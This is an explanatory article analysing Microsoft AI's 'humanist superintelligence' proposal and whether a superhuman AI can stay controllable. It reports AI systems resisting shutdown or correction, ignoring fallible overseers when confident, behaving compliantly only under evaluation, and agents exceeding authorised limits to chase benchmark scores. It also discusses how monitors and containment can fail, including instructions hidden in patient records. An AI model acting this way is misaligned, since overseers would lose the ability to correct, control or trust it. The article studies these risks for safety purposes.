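# Is controllable superintelligence coherent? The dispute over Microsoft AI's humanist superintelligence

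## What does Microsoft AI mean by a superintelligence that stays under control?

Humanist superintelligence (HSI) is Microsoft AI's name for very advanced artificial intelligence that its makers intend to keep controllable, limited and in the service of people. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, set out the idea in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay published on the division's website on 6 November 2025. He proposes a system far more capable than people that people would permanently control, a combination that critics in AI safety think is hard to achieve. The dispute is over whether such a system is possible and whether it would remain under control once built.

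### Suleyman, OpenAI and the new team

Suleyman founded the AI laboratory DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Google bought it in 2014, as Albergotti (2025) recounts in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. He later started Inflection AI, and in March 2024 he moved to Microsoft with several of its researchers to run consumer products such as the assistant Copilot. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then capped the size of the models Microsoft could train and barred it from its own research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks). The technology news site The Decoder reported that the ban would have lasted until 2030.

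Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declares AGI, the agreement still caps its computing power, at a level well above what the leading models of the time needed. Microsoft also kept a stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI and its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

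Nine days later Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. He leads it, and Karén Simonyan, who came with him from Inflection, is chief scientist. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he said the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day. The team's name was a pointed choice because, as Albergotti notes, hundreds of prominent people, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had called for a ban on superintelligence a month earlier.

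### The terms

Suleyman writes that if AGI is the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, then superintelligence goes far beyond that performance. He says such a system would have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, and so would probably keep improving "across all conceivable activities". He also uses the word more loosely, for a system that excels in a single field. His passage on "medical superintelligence" sets a still lower standard of "expert level performance" in diagnosis, which good human doctors already reach, along with highly capable planning and prediction in clinics. The distinction matters because a "domain specific superintelligence" is a fairly ordinary engineering target in the loose sense, even though the strict definition rules it out.

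In the essay, Suleyman defines containing a system as being able to "secure and control" it, which means limiting what it can do, whatever its aims. Cutting its network connection and giving it an off switch are both forms of containment. He defines aligning a system as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. Researchers usually call a system aligned only if its aims and conduct match what people intend and value, which is a stricter standard because a system could harm nobody and still spend its time on something nobody wanted. Suleyman argues that because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, people would have to contain and align it constantly and forever, and every laboratory, startup and government would have to take part.

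He leaves two other terms, "autonomy" and "domain-specific", undefined. Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human approval. A domain-specific system works in a single field, such as medical diagnosis, either because it has no abilities outside that field or because its operator forbids their use. For example, a program might be able to read X-rays and do nothing else, or a hospital might instruct a general model to discuss only X-rays, which leaves its other abilities intact.

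### Three limits

The essay contains three separate limits, though Suleyman does not number them. HSI is to be limited in domain, in autonomy and in standing.

The limit on domain means that Microsoft would build a series of focused systems, each starting from a particular social problem, instead of one system that beats all people at everything. Suleyman rests most of his safety argument on this focus, writing that it makes for "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He does not explain why, but presumably his reasoning is that a system that knows medicine, and nothing of computer security, finance or persuasion, has fewer ways to do damage or to get around the people in charge of it.

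Suleyman promises "real restrictions" on autonomy but doesn't say which actions would need approval or who would give it. He was a little more concrete in his launch interview with Albergotti. Today's models work internally on long columns of numbers that people cannot read, and Suleyman said people must be able to control models in language they understand, even if that makes the models less capable. He called this "a very tough tradeoff".

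Microsoft AI intends HSI to be "a subordinate, controllable AI", with humans always ranking above it, staying in control and having the last word.

A system can meet one of these limits without meeting the others. A chess engine is extremely narrow, but it picks every move without asking anyone. A system that only answered questions, on any subject, would be broad but have very little autonomy. A good civil servant is broad and acts on her own initiative, but is still subordinate to a minister. So a system could meet the limits on domain and autonomy and fail on standing, or the other way round. Suleyman's goal is the limit on standing, and the other two look like means to it. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that narrowing a system and restricting its freedom to act will keep it subordinate even when it far outperforms the people above it.

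Suleyman's official definition of HSI, in *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), is "advanced AI designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". It leaves out how this would be achieved and mentions neither domain nor autonomy. Because the definition makes control part of what the term means, a system that escaped its makers' control would not count as HSI, so "HSI might be uncontrollable" is not an objection. The open questions are whether any system with superhuman abilities could meet the definition, and how its builders would know that theirs did.

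### What it would be for

Suleyman gives three applications. Everyone who wants a "perfect and cheap" AI companion would have one to help them learn, act, be productive and feel supported. It would also work alongside teachers to tailor lessons to each student. Medical superintelligence would make expert diagnosis and treatment available everywhere, and he cites MAI-DxO, an experimental diagnostic system, as an early sign of it. In clean energy, AI would help to design materials and batteries, run grids and supply chains, remove carbon and make fusion power work. He predicts that renewable generation and storage will be cheap and abundant before 2040.

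Only medicine looks much like a domain. Energy is a problem rather than a domain, and the work he lists for it involves chemistry, manufacturing and logistics. A companion is hardly confined, since its user can bring up anything. When Suleyman presented Copilot as "an AI companion for everyone" in April 2025, in remarks that TelecomTalk quotes, he recommended it for a quick factual answer, a long exploratory debate or unwinding after a hard day. A companion that is to "act" and "get things done" is also hard to reconcile with the limit on autonomy. Even medicine partly reaches people through the companion, since almost a fifth of Copilot's daily queries concern health, according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), a write-up of an interview he gave to the Financial Times.

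A defender could answer that a companion need not be superhuman across this whole range. It could be reliable, patient and about as knowledgeable as a well-read friend, with superhuman ability kept for medicine and materials. That would preserve the limit on domain, but the companion, the first of the three applications, would no longer be a superintelligence. Alongside its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which is to guide its models from 2027, Microsoft AI advertises a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and a coding model that it describes as "agentic". Neither is a superintelligence, and they do not settle the matter, but they suggest that Microsoft, like its rivals, builds general models first and specialises them afterwards.

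### Cautious claims and strong ones

Suleyman's claims about how much the limits would achieve range from careful to absolute. At his most careful, he says only that the systems "tend towards the domain specific" and that their problems are "less severe", and he hopes that specialisation and restricted autonomy "can avoid some of the risks". This version of the proposal is modest and hard to dispute, since narrower systems with less freedom to act are probably safer than broader ones with more.

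At the other end, he describes an AI that "can't open a Pandora's Box" and that delivers all the goodness of science and invention without the uncontrollable risks. He also writes that HSI always serves human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Taken literally, that would make HSI safe even if this research never succeeded.

Suleyman admits that no AI developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer" to the question of how to guarantee that such a system is safe, and he invites anyone who finds this overly dramatic to send a rebuttal. Heads of laboratories don't usually write this when announcing a superintelligence team.

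The strong statements and the admission can be partly reconciled. On a charitable reading, the admission is about the unbounded, self-improving kind of superintelligence, and HSI is a way to avoid it. Suleyman writes that, until somebody has the answer, people should consider routes toward superintelligence, routes away from it and "an altogether alternative form of it". But he also counts containment and value alignment among the "basics" of HSI, so HSI still needs some version of the containment and alignment that nobody has, though perhaps an easier one. On the day the essay appeared, he also told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves or their successors, and that Microsoft was pursuing it "and we should". Self-improvement is his own reason for thinking that the work of containment can never stop. Including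 it makes HSI much more like the unbounded kind, unless people approve each step of the improvement. Suleyman acknowledged to Axios that deciding when and how to let systems learn on their own was difficult to manage.

### Later statements

The next day, 7 November, Suleyman (2025) published a shorter version, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, in Project Syndicate. In the text as reprinted by Business & Finance, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), the limits on domain and standing are firmer. The earlier essay's "tend towards" has become "we must focus on domain-specific superintelligence", and the system must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". The limit on autonomy is looser. The thing to avoid at all costs is now an entity with "total autonomy", whereas the earlier essay rejected "high degrees" of it. An agent that works alone for a week and then reports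 back has a high degree of autonomy, but far from total autonomy. The opening paragraph still defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "at all tasks".

Later that month Business Insider reported Suleyman describing unbounded superintelligence as an "anti-goal", something to avoid. In the Financial Times interview of February 2026, as quoted by Stellar Moments, he said that his "personal mission at Microsoft is to build superintelligence", and complained that some other laboratories assume that a system smarter than all people combined is both inevitable and desirable. He said people should build a superintelligence only if they are sure they can control it. This test is demanding, and clearer than anything in the essay. Combined with the admission that nobody has a reassuring answer, it means that nobody should build a superintelligence yet.

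Suleyman has not softened the admission since. In his September 2026 essay *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that AI systems must remain followers of human instructions and writes that controlling something more capable than all of humanity is "already an immense challenge". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that on 7 December 2026 Suleyman said of safety, alignment and containment, "I think it's the only thing that matters". He added that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the most advanced models, which is a small margin for a company that considers the problem unsolved.

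### Three charges

People who doubt the proposal may be making any of three charges, and an answer to one is often no answer to the others.

One charge is that the idea contradicts itself. The critic holds either that no system can be both far more capable than people and under their control, or that a system confined to one domain is not a superintelligence. Because this is a claim about what is possible at all, a single consistent description of such a system would refute it, even if no engineer knew how to build one. Whether the charge holds depends largely on whether "superintelligence" is used in its strict or loose sense.

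A critic may instead accept that a controllable superintelligence is possible but argue that nobody knows how to build one. Suleyman concedes much of this. Answering the objection would require a method, and evidence that the method still works when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it.

The remaining charge is that Microsoft, or somebody else, could build such a system but it would not last. Its owners might lift the limits because a freer system earns more, rivals without limits might overtake it (Suleyman himself worries that less safe models could develop faster), or the system might outgrow restrictions that had worked earlier. This objection applies especially to the word "forever" in the Project Syndicate version. One working system would be enough to answer the charges of contradiction and ignorance, but whether it would still be under control ten years later depends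 on laws, markets and the conduct of other companies as well as on its design.

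## Can something far more capable than people be reliably controlled?

Few alignment researchers seem to have answered Suleyman's essay in print, but readers discussed it on a web forum where many of them post. The person who shared it there was shocked that it came from Microsoft, and thought that although some people might call it safety washing, it came across as an honest attempt to think about the future. A commenter wrote that Microsoft has no idea how to stop such a system from going rogue and killing everyone. Both could be right, since a company can be sincere about a problem it can't solve. The commenter gave no argument, but there are arguments in an older literature about AI in general.

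### Why a capable system might resist correction

The general case begins with instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give a capable agent the same intermediate aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Suppose a company sets a system the goal of finding a better battery material. The system can't find one if it is switched off, so staying in operation serves the goal. More computing power would let it test more candidates. If its owners redirected it to fertilisers, it would stop looking for the battery material, so it also has a reason to keep its goal as it is. The same aims would follow if the goal were a cancer drug or a railway timetable.

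This argument doesn't depend on malice or a survival instinct. Suleyman points out that language models lack the biological drive to stay alive, but a system could resist shutdown simply because shutdown would leave its task unfinished.

The argument also assumes that the system pursues some outcome over time (designs that avoid this are a separate matter), understands that people could interfere, and has a way to stop them that would help its goal more than hurt it. A weak system fails the last condition, because its operators would catch it and retrain it. A much more capable system might meet it, so good behaviour in weak systems is limited evidence about strong ones. Even when all these conditions hold, the thesis shows only that resistance would often be useful, not that any particular system would resist.

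The obvious remedy is to build a system that readily lets people correct it, change it or shut it down, which researchers call corrigibility. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues tried to specify this property and set four requirements. The system must tolerate shutdown and correction. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair its safety mechanisms when they break, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve these properties in any subsystem or new version of itself that it builds.

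Even a single shutdown button is hard to get right. Suppose a system expects its normal work to be worth 100 points and a shutdown to be worth 20. It then gains 80 points by keeping people away from the button. If the designers raise the reward for shutdown to 150, it gains 50 points by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. They could instead add exactly 80 points to shutdown, so that both outcomes are worth 100. The system then has no reason to cause or prevent a shutdown, but it also has no reason to maintain the button. If keeping the button connected takes effort worth one point, the system will let the connection fail, and it gains nothing by giving its successors a button. Soares and colleagues found no scheme that met all of their requirements.

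Researchers have made some progress since. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between a longer run and a shorter one. He and his colleagues then trained simple agents in small simulated grids to behave roughly this way. These agents are very far from superintelligence, but the results suggest that corrigibility is hard to specify rather than contradictory.

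A defender of Microsoft could also object that Soares and colleagues analysed agents that maximise a numerical score, and that nobody programs a language model that way. It might instead learn deference from its training, much as it learns grammar. But its makers would then have no proof that the deference holds, and would have to infer it from tests.

### What computability theory rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian, Antonio Fernández Anta and colleagues argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible, because it would require a procedure that can determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people.

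The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect harm-checker existed. For any harmless program T, someone could write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so running the checker on it would reveal whether T stops. This would work for every T, which Turing showed is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

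The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can judge every possible program correctly. By similar reasoning, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever crash, yet engineers have proved that particular programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, meet their specifications. Designers can choose a program they are able to verify and refuse to run the rest, so they don't have to judge every possible program. A checker that approves a program only when it has a proof of safety need never approve a harmful one, though it will also reject some harmless ones.

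A large practical difficulty remains. Nobody has defined harm to people precisely enough for a proof. Current models consist of enormous tables of learned numbers, which are far harder to verify than code that engineers write. A system that keeps learning also stops being the program its makers checked. These problems support the charge that nobody knows how to build a controllable superintelligence, but they are little evidence that the idea contradicts itself.

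### When deferring to people stops paying

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues argue that a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it aimed at whatever a person wants but was unsure what that is. The system could then learn something from the person's decision to switch it off.

For example, suppose a system estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −5. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the system proposes the action and waits, a faultless user will allow it when it is good and block it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is worth 2 points more, so the system has a reason to keep the switch working.

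If the user errs with probability *e*, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 6 − 8*e*. If the user errs more than a quarter of the time, deferring is worth less than the 4 points the system gets by acting alone.

The tolerance for error shrinks as the system's judgement improves. With the same payoffs of +10 and −5, it changes as follows:

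| System's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless user | Error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 80% | 7 | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.25 | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 9.85 | 9.9 | 0.5% |

A superintelligence would presumably be confident about many things on which its overseers often err, so in this model it would often have no reason to wait for them. If its goals match theirs and its confidence is justified, the overseers get more of what they want when it ignores them. But they can't distinguish this system from one that is equally confident and wrong, which is the situation they wanted the switch for.

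The result depends heavily on the stakes. If a bad outcome loses 1,000 points instead of 5, a system that is 99 percent confident should expect to lose 0.1 points by acting at once. Deferring is then better than either acting or switching off, unless the user is wrong almost half the time. So a system that took a small chance of disaster seriously would have good reason to consult even quite fallible people. This is probably the model's most encouraging result for Suleyman, although it applies only to decisions where the system recognizes the danger.

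The model also assumes that the system's only aim is to benefit the user. A system with some other goal learns nothing useful from a veto and has no reason to allow one. The system's estimates must also be sound. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a system can lose its incentive to defer if its designers program it with mistaken beliefs about human preferences. Finally, the model assumes that the user decides independently. A real system could help its user decide more reliably by explaining the choice well, or could talk the user into saying yes.

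### Containment first, and a promise to stop

In January 2026 Suleyman argued that containment has to come before alignment, because developers can't steer a system they can't contain. Containment doesn't rely on the weakest assumption of the off-switch game, that the system will choose to defer to people. If people can limit what a system can do, they are protected even when its goals turn out to be wrong.

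But a contained system is useful only if people can use its output, such as a drug, a design or advice. If the system is far better than its overseers at the task, they can't fully check the result, so acting on it means trusting the system. The overseers could use only what they can verify, which would be fairly safe but would give up some of the benefit of superintelligence. They could also limit the system to one domain in the hope that its results would be easier to check. Containment therefore gives people more time and limits damage, but using the system's full ability still requires alignment.

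Suleyman also told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape its control. This promise makes control a condition of the project and not just a hope. But to keep it, Microsoft would have to notice the loss of control early enough, and somebody would have to judge the evidence while rivals kept working. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Suleyman called on laboratories to disclose how capable their models are "to responsible third parties". Such disclosure could make the promise easier to check. He also listed obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies, starting with who would count as neutral, and declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that other laboratories were discussing.

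### The draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI's most detailed answer so far is its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the clauses on control. Models may not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. They must keep their reasoning visible and may not conceal actions or obscure their communication. They must stay within the bounds an operator requests and may not widen their own goals. Any sub-agent a model delegates work to must have limits at least as strict as the model's and must obey shutdown instructions. *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the code also bans models from changing their conduct when they detect an evaluation.

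These clauses are close to what Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015, which was a system that accepts shutdown, does not deceive, and makes sure that anything it creates also accepts shutdown. Microsoft has therefore adopted much of their specification, but the hard part has always been building a system that satisfies it.

Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft does not yet use the draft's principles in training. The company planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026. Gibson gives the length of the public consultation as six weeks and EconoTimes as nine. On 1 December, EconoTimes described Microsoft as still drafting the code.

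Even if Microsoft trained a model on such a rule, that might not secure the behaviour. Developers can use a written rule to produce examples of good conduct and to grade a model's answers, and training then strengthens whatever earned good grades. That may be a settled readiness to accept shutdown or a habit of looking compliant in situations that resemble a test, and the two are hard to tell apart during testing. The ban on behaving differently under evaluation has the same weakness, because a model that broke it would appear to obey it whenever it was being evaluated.

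Visible reasoning would help because overseers could check what a system plans as well as what it does. But it helps only to the extent that the written reasoning matches the computation that produces the behaviour, and a rule against concealment can't establish that match by itself.

Microsoft doesn't claim that the text of its draft code of conduct is enough. The draft also relies on "classifiers, monitoring, deployment controls, and incident response processes" (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). Publishing the code also gives outsiders a standard for judging the company. Laws against fraud similarly depend on auditors and courts as well as on accountants' consciences. But auditors can usually follow the accounts, and Microsoft would need monitors that can follow a system more capable than they are.

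### Training a model to think it may be conscious

Two days after the draft appeared, Suleyman accused Anthropic of making control harder through Claude's constitution, a document it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. In the constitution, Anthropic writes that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Suleyman argues that a model trained on such ideas will come to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and that controlling a system that believes this "may well be impossible". He grants that Anthropic is acting in good faith but wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from training documents, according to *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* (Dastin, 2026).

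Anthropic treats the uncertainty as a reason for caution. Lichtenberg notes that the company has let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, primarily as part of its exploratory work on AI welfare. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Asked on a podcast whether Microsoft would ever take a similar approach, Suleyman answered, "No. Not while I'm around."

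Microsoft and Anthropic disagree more about refusal than about shutdown. Suleyman objects to a passage in Claude's constitution that invites Claude to "act as a conscientious objector and refuse to help us" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). But the constitution also tells Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and to object only by legitimate means. Microsoft wants subordinate models, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* says they "must not refuse legitimate requests under the guise of safety and compliance". Outside a model's fixed red lines, having it refuse less often means relying more on the good intentions of whoever gives the orders and less on the model's own judgement.

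Suleyman offers thin evidence that talk of welfare weakens control. He cites reports in 2026 of AI agents that exceeded their authorised limits, and asks readers to imagine that those agents had also believed their creators were unfairly imprisoning them. But by his own account the agents were pursuing a high benchmark score, which makes them a better example of instrumental convergence than of grievance. His claim is still plausible, because a model that learns from human writing could copy how people behave when they think their rights are being violated. Developers could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without passages about welfare and comparing how they respond to shutdown.

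One forum commenter partly agrees with Suleyman. The commenter argues that a fully aligned system would care only about people and would decline moral consideration for itself, so raising the subject in training encourages selfishness. Others replied that if people care about the welfare of AI systems, a system that shares their values would too.

Suleyman has a stronger argument when he says that Claude's remarks about its possible feelings prove nothing, since Anthropic trained it on those ideas. By the same reasoning, if a model were trained on the statement in Microsoft's draft code that AI "is not conscious", its denials would prove nothing either.

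Another objection to humanist superintelligence is that it would wrong the system. The commenter who doubted that Microsoft could prevent a rogue AI also thought the plan would be horrible if it worked, because it would create a mind much smarter than its owner with no goals apart from the owner's wishes. Suleyman replies that only a being with a biological pain network can suffer, so the system cannot be wronged. If he is right, the objection fails. But he concedes in his essay that the science of consciousness "is not settled", and better methods of control would not settle it.

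## Can a superintelligence be confined to one domain?

Suleyman expects humanist superintelligence to be easier to control mainly because it would be a series of specialized systems. A system that knows nothing about people, computers or its own off switch can't work out how to keep people away from the switch, so its makers could build it without first solving corrigibility. Chess engines have played far better than people for decades without needing to be contained. But it is unclear whether such systems could do the work Suleyman has in mind, or whether Microsoft is building them.

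### The case for narrow systems

The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for narrow AI systems in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Aguirre describes AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People have all three properties, so a machine that also had them could replace people wholesale. He wants governments to prevent smarter-than-human systems that combine all three, and he calls the controllable systems that remain "Tool AI".

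In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre ranks tools by how many of the properties they have. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither broad nor very capable. A small language model is only general, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is very capable but only at one game. He considers tools with only one property the least worrying. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he expects that managing them will take major effort. He doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

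Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, has argued for the same policy. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he said tool AI could bring an inspiring future without AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", as quoted in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024).

AlphaFold is probably the best example of the domain-specific superintelligence Microsoft AI wants. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures, and it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. No person can do what AlphaFold does, so it is already a superintelligence in Suleyman's loose sense. It also can't hold a conversation or make a plan, so "domain-specific superintelligence"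 in that sense is not a contradiction.

Neither Aguirre nor Tegmark appears to have commented publicly on Microsoft's plan. The plan resembles theirs, but Aguirre sets conditions that Suleyman does not. Aguirre wants the makers of any tool with some autonomy to guarantee limits on what it can do, by giving a probability of failure and justifying that number. He also thinks tools are "probably manageable" only while they remain about as powerful as the leading systems of 2025, whereas Suleyman wants to build systems far more powerful than those.

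### What MAI-DxO does

Suleyman's own example of a domain-specific superintelligence in the making is MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. He co-wrote the paper that introduced it, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The player, a doctor or an AI system, sees two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only the findings the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model invents a plausible result, so that a gap in the file isn't a clue. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the price of the visits and tests.

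MAI-DxO has one language model act out a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three most likely diagnoses and revises the ranking after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks the tests that would best distinguish them, Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and Dr. Stewardship opposes expensive tests that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist checks for inconsistencies and invalid test names. The panel debates and then asks a question, orders a test or gives its diagnosis. Most medical AI, by contrast, takes in all the symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

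The 2025 results were as follows. GPT-4o and o3 are general models from OpenAI.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

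Suleyman's essay compares MAI-DxO's 85 percent with human doctors who "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. Both parts of this comparison are wrong. Twenty percent was the average of the 21 doctors, and the best of them reached 41 percent. The version that scored 85 percent also spent more than twice as much as the doctors. The version with a budget spent about a fifth less than the doctors and was 80 percent accurate, which is still a striking result.

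The doctors also worked under unusual conditions. All were generalists, who in practice might refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers barred them from search engines, language models and other online sources. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case and attempted only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the figures for the AI systems cover all 304. None of the patients was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that wasn't there.

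Microsoft published a further evaluation in *Science* in October 2026 that deals with some of these problems. MAI-DxO scored 83 percent on the complex cases, while doctors scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and the doctors scored 47 percent. The doctors still worked alone, and the cases were still simulations. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date. Patients who agreed would talk to MAI-DxO in addition to receiving their normal care (Сизов, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, 2026). The researchers would then compare its advice with the doctors'.

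### Narrow ability and narrow use

AlphaFold is narrow because it has no other abilities. A developer can also give a general model a narrow job, as Microsoft did with MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues wrote instructions and software around an existing model without retraining it. Microsoft AI wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that this system "turns any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians". Nori and colleagues tried it with models from several companies and raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. The o3 model that plays the five doctors can also write software, explain tax law and draft a persuasive letter.

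Most of the diagnostic skill of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's leading example of a specialist, comes from the general model too. In the *Science* results, as Сизов reports them, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9 percent on the complex cases with only a short prompt, and MAI-DxO added about four points. It raised the newer GPT-5.5 from 72 to almost 87 percent, and Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4 to almost 69 percent, which is still well below GPT-5 alone. On the emergency cases, it made little difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in tests by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel, which included real emergency patients' cases.

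This matters for Suleyman's claim that specialists are easier to contain. Nobody has to stop a medical system from using abilities it doesn't have, but if it has abilities outside medicine that its job doesn't call for, safety depends on the restrictions around it.

Such restrictions can still be useful. MAI-DxO can only output a question, a test order or a diagnosis. If the software passes on nothing else, the model can't transfer money or copy itself to another computer, even if it knows how. Security engineers routinely limit programs in this way. But the questions are free text addressed to a person, so a persuasive model could use them to influence that person. An attacker might hide instructions in a patient's records. And anyone with access to the same model could give it a different job with fewer restrictions.

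This is not very alarming with o3, which is not a superintelligence. But if Microsoft replaced o3 with a far more capable general model, it would face the containment problem that Suleyman says nobody has solved. In Aguirre's terms, the system would have both intelligence and generality, and only the software around it would limit its autonomy. MAI-DxO is good evidence that AI can improve diagnosis, but it barely supports the claim that Microsoft's systems will be easier to contain because they are narrow.

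Microsoft may be moving toward narrower AI. It is training a health model with Mayo Clinic, which describes the model as "purpose-built for healthcare" and contrasts it with general-purpose AI. Mayo will own the model, and organisations worldwide will be able to use it after validation, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*. Its abilities may still be broad, because developers often make medical models by further training a general model, which leaves most of its other abilities in place. Microsoft also continues to develop general models. In November 2026 Suleyman said that its MAI-2 Base was "in the same ballpark" as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at predicting text (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*).

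### Leaving knowledge out

Developers can make a language model narrower by removing subjects from the text it learns from. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Quentin Anthony and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out documents related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But they could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine may be able to find and use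 what was removed.

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford went further in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), where they tried to keep models from learning medicine. They filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology. The method worked better as models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as poor at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

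So developers can train a language model that truly lacks knowledge of a subject, at least at these sizes. But both teams removed only one subject from broad training data. A purely medical superintelligence would require removing nearly everything except medicine, and language models seem to get much of their fluency and reasoning from that other material. A more realistic plan, and perhaps the most defensible version of Suleyman's proposal, would keep the broad training data but leave out the subjects that would most help a system escape control, such as computer security and the methods its overseers use.

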